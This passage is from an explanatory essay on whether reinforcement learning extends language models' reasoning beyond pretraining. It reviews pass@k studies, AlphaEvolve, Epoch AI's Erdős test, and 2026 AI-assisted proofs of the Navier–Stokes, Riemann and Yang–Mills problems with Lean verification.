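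Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, though. In the American competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23 percent chance of including the right one. Lucky guesses are much less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests. Using the base model also requires a way to recognise the one correct attempt among 256. A 2 percent chance is valuable if a checker can do that, but otherwise the correct answer may be impossible to pick out.

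In the best-known reply, *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed at every attempt. But on some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the longer training did not improve the score at large k, or even reduced it, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The original was also not a true base model, because it had already learned from worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

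More recent work suggests that the choice of problems matters a great deal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model when training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial tasks so that its researchers knew what each stage had taught. When the model had 128 attempts at each problem, reinforcement learning produced real gains only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

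Such a curriculum might work because a model can learn from short problems before it can solve long ones. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, so in practice it would never succeed and would have no correct proofs to learn from. On a three-step problem, it succeeds one time in eight. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 95 percent per step, it completes the 50-step proof about 8 percent of the time.

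Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The base model could take every step but would almost never produce the whole proof. Because a base model assigns some probability to every text, the claim that a proof was "already in" the model means little without a limit on the number of attempts.

### What each answer would mean for the argument

If Yue and colleagues are right, prediction had already taught the base models to solve these problems, and later training only made success more reliable. That undermines the strong conclusion that prediction cannot produce such abilities. If Liu and colleagues are right, training on outcomes can add some abilities that prediction doesn't teach. That would support the sceptics' view of prediction, but it would also remove a reason to think that today's systems can't go beyond what people have written.

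The most plausible reading of the evidence is that pretraining supplies most of the steps, while training on answers makes the model reliable enough to combine many of them. The trained models' success must come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both, so it is hard to argue both that reinforcement learning adds nothing and that the base model has no mathematical ability.

Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, can give it reasoning patterns that the base model lacked. This form of imitation learning added more to the model's reasoning than reinforcement learning did. The stronger model's text includes the intermediate steps, as the reversed paths did in the star puzzle, while human papers mostly leave them out.

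Newer base models are also less useful as evidence, because the internet now contains many worked solutions from AI models, some of which had been trained on checked answers. If a base model is trained on these solutions, part of its ability may come from the other models' reinforcement learning.

### A search that keeps what scores well

A checker can also help without changing a model's weights. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better computer programs. It used post-trained Gemini models to propose changes to a program, then ran each new version and scored it automatically. It stored the best versions in a database and put some of them into the next prompt for the models to improve. People wrote the scoring program and usually supplied a starting program.

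AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

These were mostly problems where a score can rise a little at a time, such as packing more shapes into a space. A search can then start from a mediocre answer and improve it gradually, which isn't possible in the same way when only a complete proof counts. The best-scoring program need not be one the model was likely to write, because the model only has to produce it once for the search to score it and keep it. This answers the typicality doubt in practice, as long as someone can write the scoring program.

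### Sixty-eight problems nobody had solved

Companies choose which of their successes to announce. When OpenAI said on 1 August 2026 that its model Astra had made ten advances on open problems, it did not disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. There was also reason for caution about whether the results were new. In October 2025, OpenAI's then vice president of science had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

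A month after the August announcement, Epoch AI published a test that also counts failures. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about them, selected 68 open ones that he considered difficult and important. Five post-trained models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). They had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers on file.

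The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the previous ones. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI concludes that AI breakthroughs on such problems are "real but still fairly uncommon".

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra outside the official test, with larger budgets and different software around the model. Counting these, Astra solved five problems:

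| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. By the figures in the table, the successful ones cost at most about $5,400, so over 97 percent of the money went on failures. This approach would be impractical if a mathematician had to read every failed proof, but Lean checks the proofs automatically, so the only cost of a failure is the computing.

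Epoch AI's 172 attempts on the other problems all failed, but most of those problems got only two to five attempts. A model with a 25 percent chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row 42 percent of the time. The requirement to use Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary research. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The written proof was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from proving a deep result that the paper could simply cite.

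The score of 3 percent was out of date within weeks. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by somebody, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The test measured what one model could do in August for $300 per problem, and the success rate was above zero even though someone else had chosen the problems.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

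In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven "Millennium Prize Problems". One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow does not always stay smooth.

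OpenAI had set the system to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems. It did not expect to solve any of them, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). As many as 10,000 copies of the model worked at once and sent one another 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes. They had a solution after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean. The proof describes a vortex that becomes thinner and faster without limit. It covers the "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

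According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company began the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's software. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If so, the model may have had some help from text that outsiders could not search for.

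People have been slower to verify the proof. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper by hand (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, said that the paper "is not written for humans".

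On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. That suggests roughly one publishable group of results for every eleven problems, although some of the results are only partial solutions. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

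A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 more, according to the newspaper Mint. A company representative said that about half of the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

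The proofs that came with Lean code have stronger support. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of them and confirming that they were internally consistent, although he did not claim to understand any. That check doesn't show that each Lean statement matches the problem it is supposed to solve. Other results rest only on the model's prose, so 722 is a poor measure of how many discoveries there were.

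### From a partial result to the Riemann hypothesis

Human experts have studied one result from the release more closely. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, often called the most important open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that irregularities in the spacing of prime numbers depend on where the zeta function equals zero. His hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros all have a "real part" of exactly one half. OpenAI's model produced an argument for a weaker "quasi-Riemann" result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had worked through the argument by 19 October.

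A month later, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. The day after, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written programs accept the proof. Most of OpenAI's manuscripts have had no comparable check.

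Without such checks, a system that averaged only one error per million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of getting all 17 million lines right. Lean rejects a faulty step, and the system can try again. Mistakes therefore don't have to accumulate, so the doubt about a system working from its own outputs has little force in mathematics.

Alpöge's proof was a collaboration with Claude. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in some of them. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

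People may also have been close to proving the hypothesis without AI. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished draft of a proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years. His former doctoral adviser considers it credible and free of major gaps. Even if it holds up, Claude's contribution would be no less of a discovery, because the two proofs take completely different approaches.

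OpenAI's other recent result concerns the Yang–Mills problem. Solving it requires a rigorous foundation for equations that particle physicists use every day, and a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November, five outside physicists convened by the company said they were satisfied that the Lean code matched the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet shared with anyone else.

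Another new claim, from Alpöge and Buckmaster, is that a fluid can reach infinite speed even when nothing pushes it from outside. This would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, but nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described it in November.

### What mathematicians make of the ideas

A correct proof could consist entirely of routine steps that nobody had bothered to take. Mathematicians can assess this better than Lean can, and several have described their experience. In May 2026 Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open problems from a paper about sums of whole numbers. The model solved one of them in 17 minutes. In under two hours it produced what Gowers considered doctoral-level research, according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research*.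 He said that his mathematical contribution was zero and that his prompts were not clever. A junior researcher involved called the model's key idea "completely original".

*Even more on AI and math* describes another researcher who had more trouble with the same model. It failed on two problems that he had first posted in 2015, but it solved one of them when a colleague prompted it. People evidently still differ in how much they can get out of a model, so one person's failed attempt is poor evidence that it can't solve a problem.

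Gowers returned to the subject in August, a few days after OpenAI's ten results. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, he wrote that one of them solved a problem he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he also noticed that many of the famous results were counterexamples. A proof has to cover every case, but to refute a general claim, a model needs only one object for which the claim fails, and it can keep guessing until it finds one.

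Gowers added that models can also find hard proofs, and later results support this. The breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations is a kind of counterexample, but the Riemann and quasi-Riemann results are proofs that cover infinitely many zeros. Three of Astra's five solutions in Epoch AI's attempts were also proofs. Searching for counterexamples clearly explains only part of the models' success.

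Much of the rest seems to come from an unusually powerful ability to combine known ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things "that people had toyed with" but had not put together. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. This ability is close to what janus expected from models that learn from everyone's writing at once. It goes well beyond the two-step combinations of facts that models could manage in the controlled experiments.

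Other solutions surprised specialists more. Nature (2026) reports that an amateur with no formal training used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem with a strategy experts had not expected. In another case, according to Quanta Magazine, a model used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days mathematicians solved other important problems with related techniques. Keating's first impression is that the full Riemann proof is very different from the quasi-Riemann one. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the full proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to the move with which AlphaGo astonished Go experts in 2016. AlphaGo learned from human games and then from playing against itself, so the comparison implies that practice contributed to the proof as much as imitation did.

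The typicality doubt is therefore much weaker for systems trained this way, at least in mathematics. It may still hold for base models, because no published test seems to have given a base model many attempts at these open problems.

### Correct without an explanation

Some critics deny that these results are proper mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that standard, 17 million lines that no one has read are not a proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes Lean, made a related point when he said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

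Requiring understanding would change the meaning of "proof", because a correct argument might not count as one until somebody explained it. It seems simpler to say that Alpöge and Claude have proved the hypothesis and that mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. But the critics are right that finding out something is true is only part of research. The network that predicted orbits without Newton's law had a worse form of the same shortcoming.

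We might expect this lack of explanation if systems learn to produce correct answers and nothing rewards them for clarity. R1-Zero's mixing of languages was a small example, which DeepSeek largely fixed with further training. Nobody has a similarly simple way to score whether an argument gives a mathematician insight. The quasi-Riemann proof shows that people can sometimes extract the ideas afterwards. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his profession to give more credit for this kind of work and less for being the first to prove something.

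### Where else a program can check the answer

Sceptics can reply, with good reason, that mathematics is a special case, because most research has nothing like Lean. Checking a proof in Lean takes little time or effort and is almost perfectly reliable. Developers can train a system on the results of these checks, the system can use them to correct a long argument, and outsiders can use Lean to verify the finished proof.

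But the system still has to come up with ideas to check. Mathematicians could check proofs long before Lean existed, yet they haven't settled the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. Random guessing would almost never find a long proof, so a system must already propose promising steps often enough for checking to be useful. The experiments with many attempts suggest that much of this ability probably comes from pretraining.

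Computer science is the closest to mathematics in how well answers can be checked automatically. A program can measure whether an algorithm is faster or a chip layout smaller, and AlphaEvolve relied on such measurements. The checks are weaker for ordinary software, because code can pass every test and still contain a mistake. Parts of theoretical physics can also be checked when the question is whether a conclusion follows from given equations. Lean could check the Yang–Mills proof, but no proof can show that the equations describe nature.

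In engineering and materials science, researchers can often test a design in a simulation, though the result is only as reliable as the simulation. In chemistry and biology, the real test is usually an experiment. Robots can run some experiments quickly, such as measuring a reaction's yield or how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, but the measurements are noisy and each one costs money. Claims in medicine, economics and history are much harder to check. A clinical trial can take years, and nobody can rerun a financial crisis with a different policy.

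Even a small error rate in the check makes a large difference when most attempts fail. Suppose a system makes 256 attempts and 2 percent, or about five, are right. A perfect checker would approve only those five. If the check is an experiment that approves 5 percent of wrong attempts, about 13 of those pass as well, and only 29 percent of the approved attempts are right. Training on these verdicts would also reward the wrong attempts that passed. More careful experiments would help, but they would make each attempt slower and more expensive.

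Skills learned from checkable problems might carry over to other work. Reasoning models improved on the disguised block-stacking puzzles, and rechecking work and starting again could also be useful to a chemist. But agents with strong reasoning abilities still abandoned promising research questions after a few weak tests. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

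Even in mathematics, people had already stated the problems and agreed that they mattered. Lean can't test whether a new question is worth asking, and training that rewards only proofs does little to train a model to look for one.
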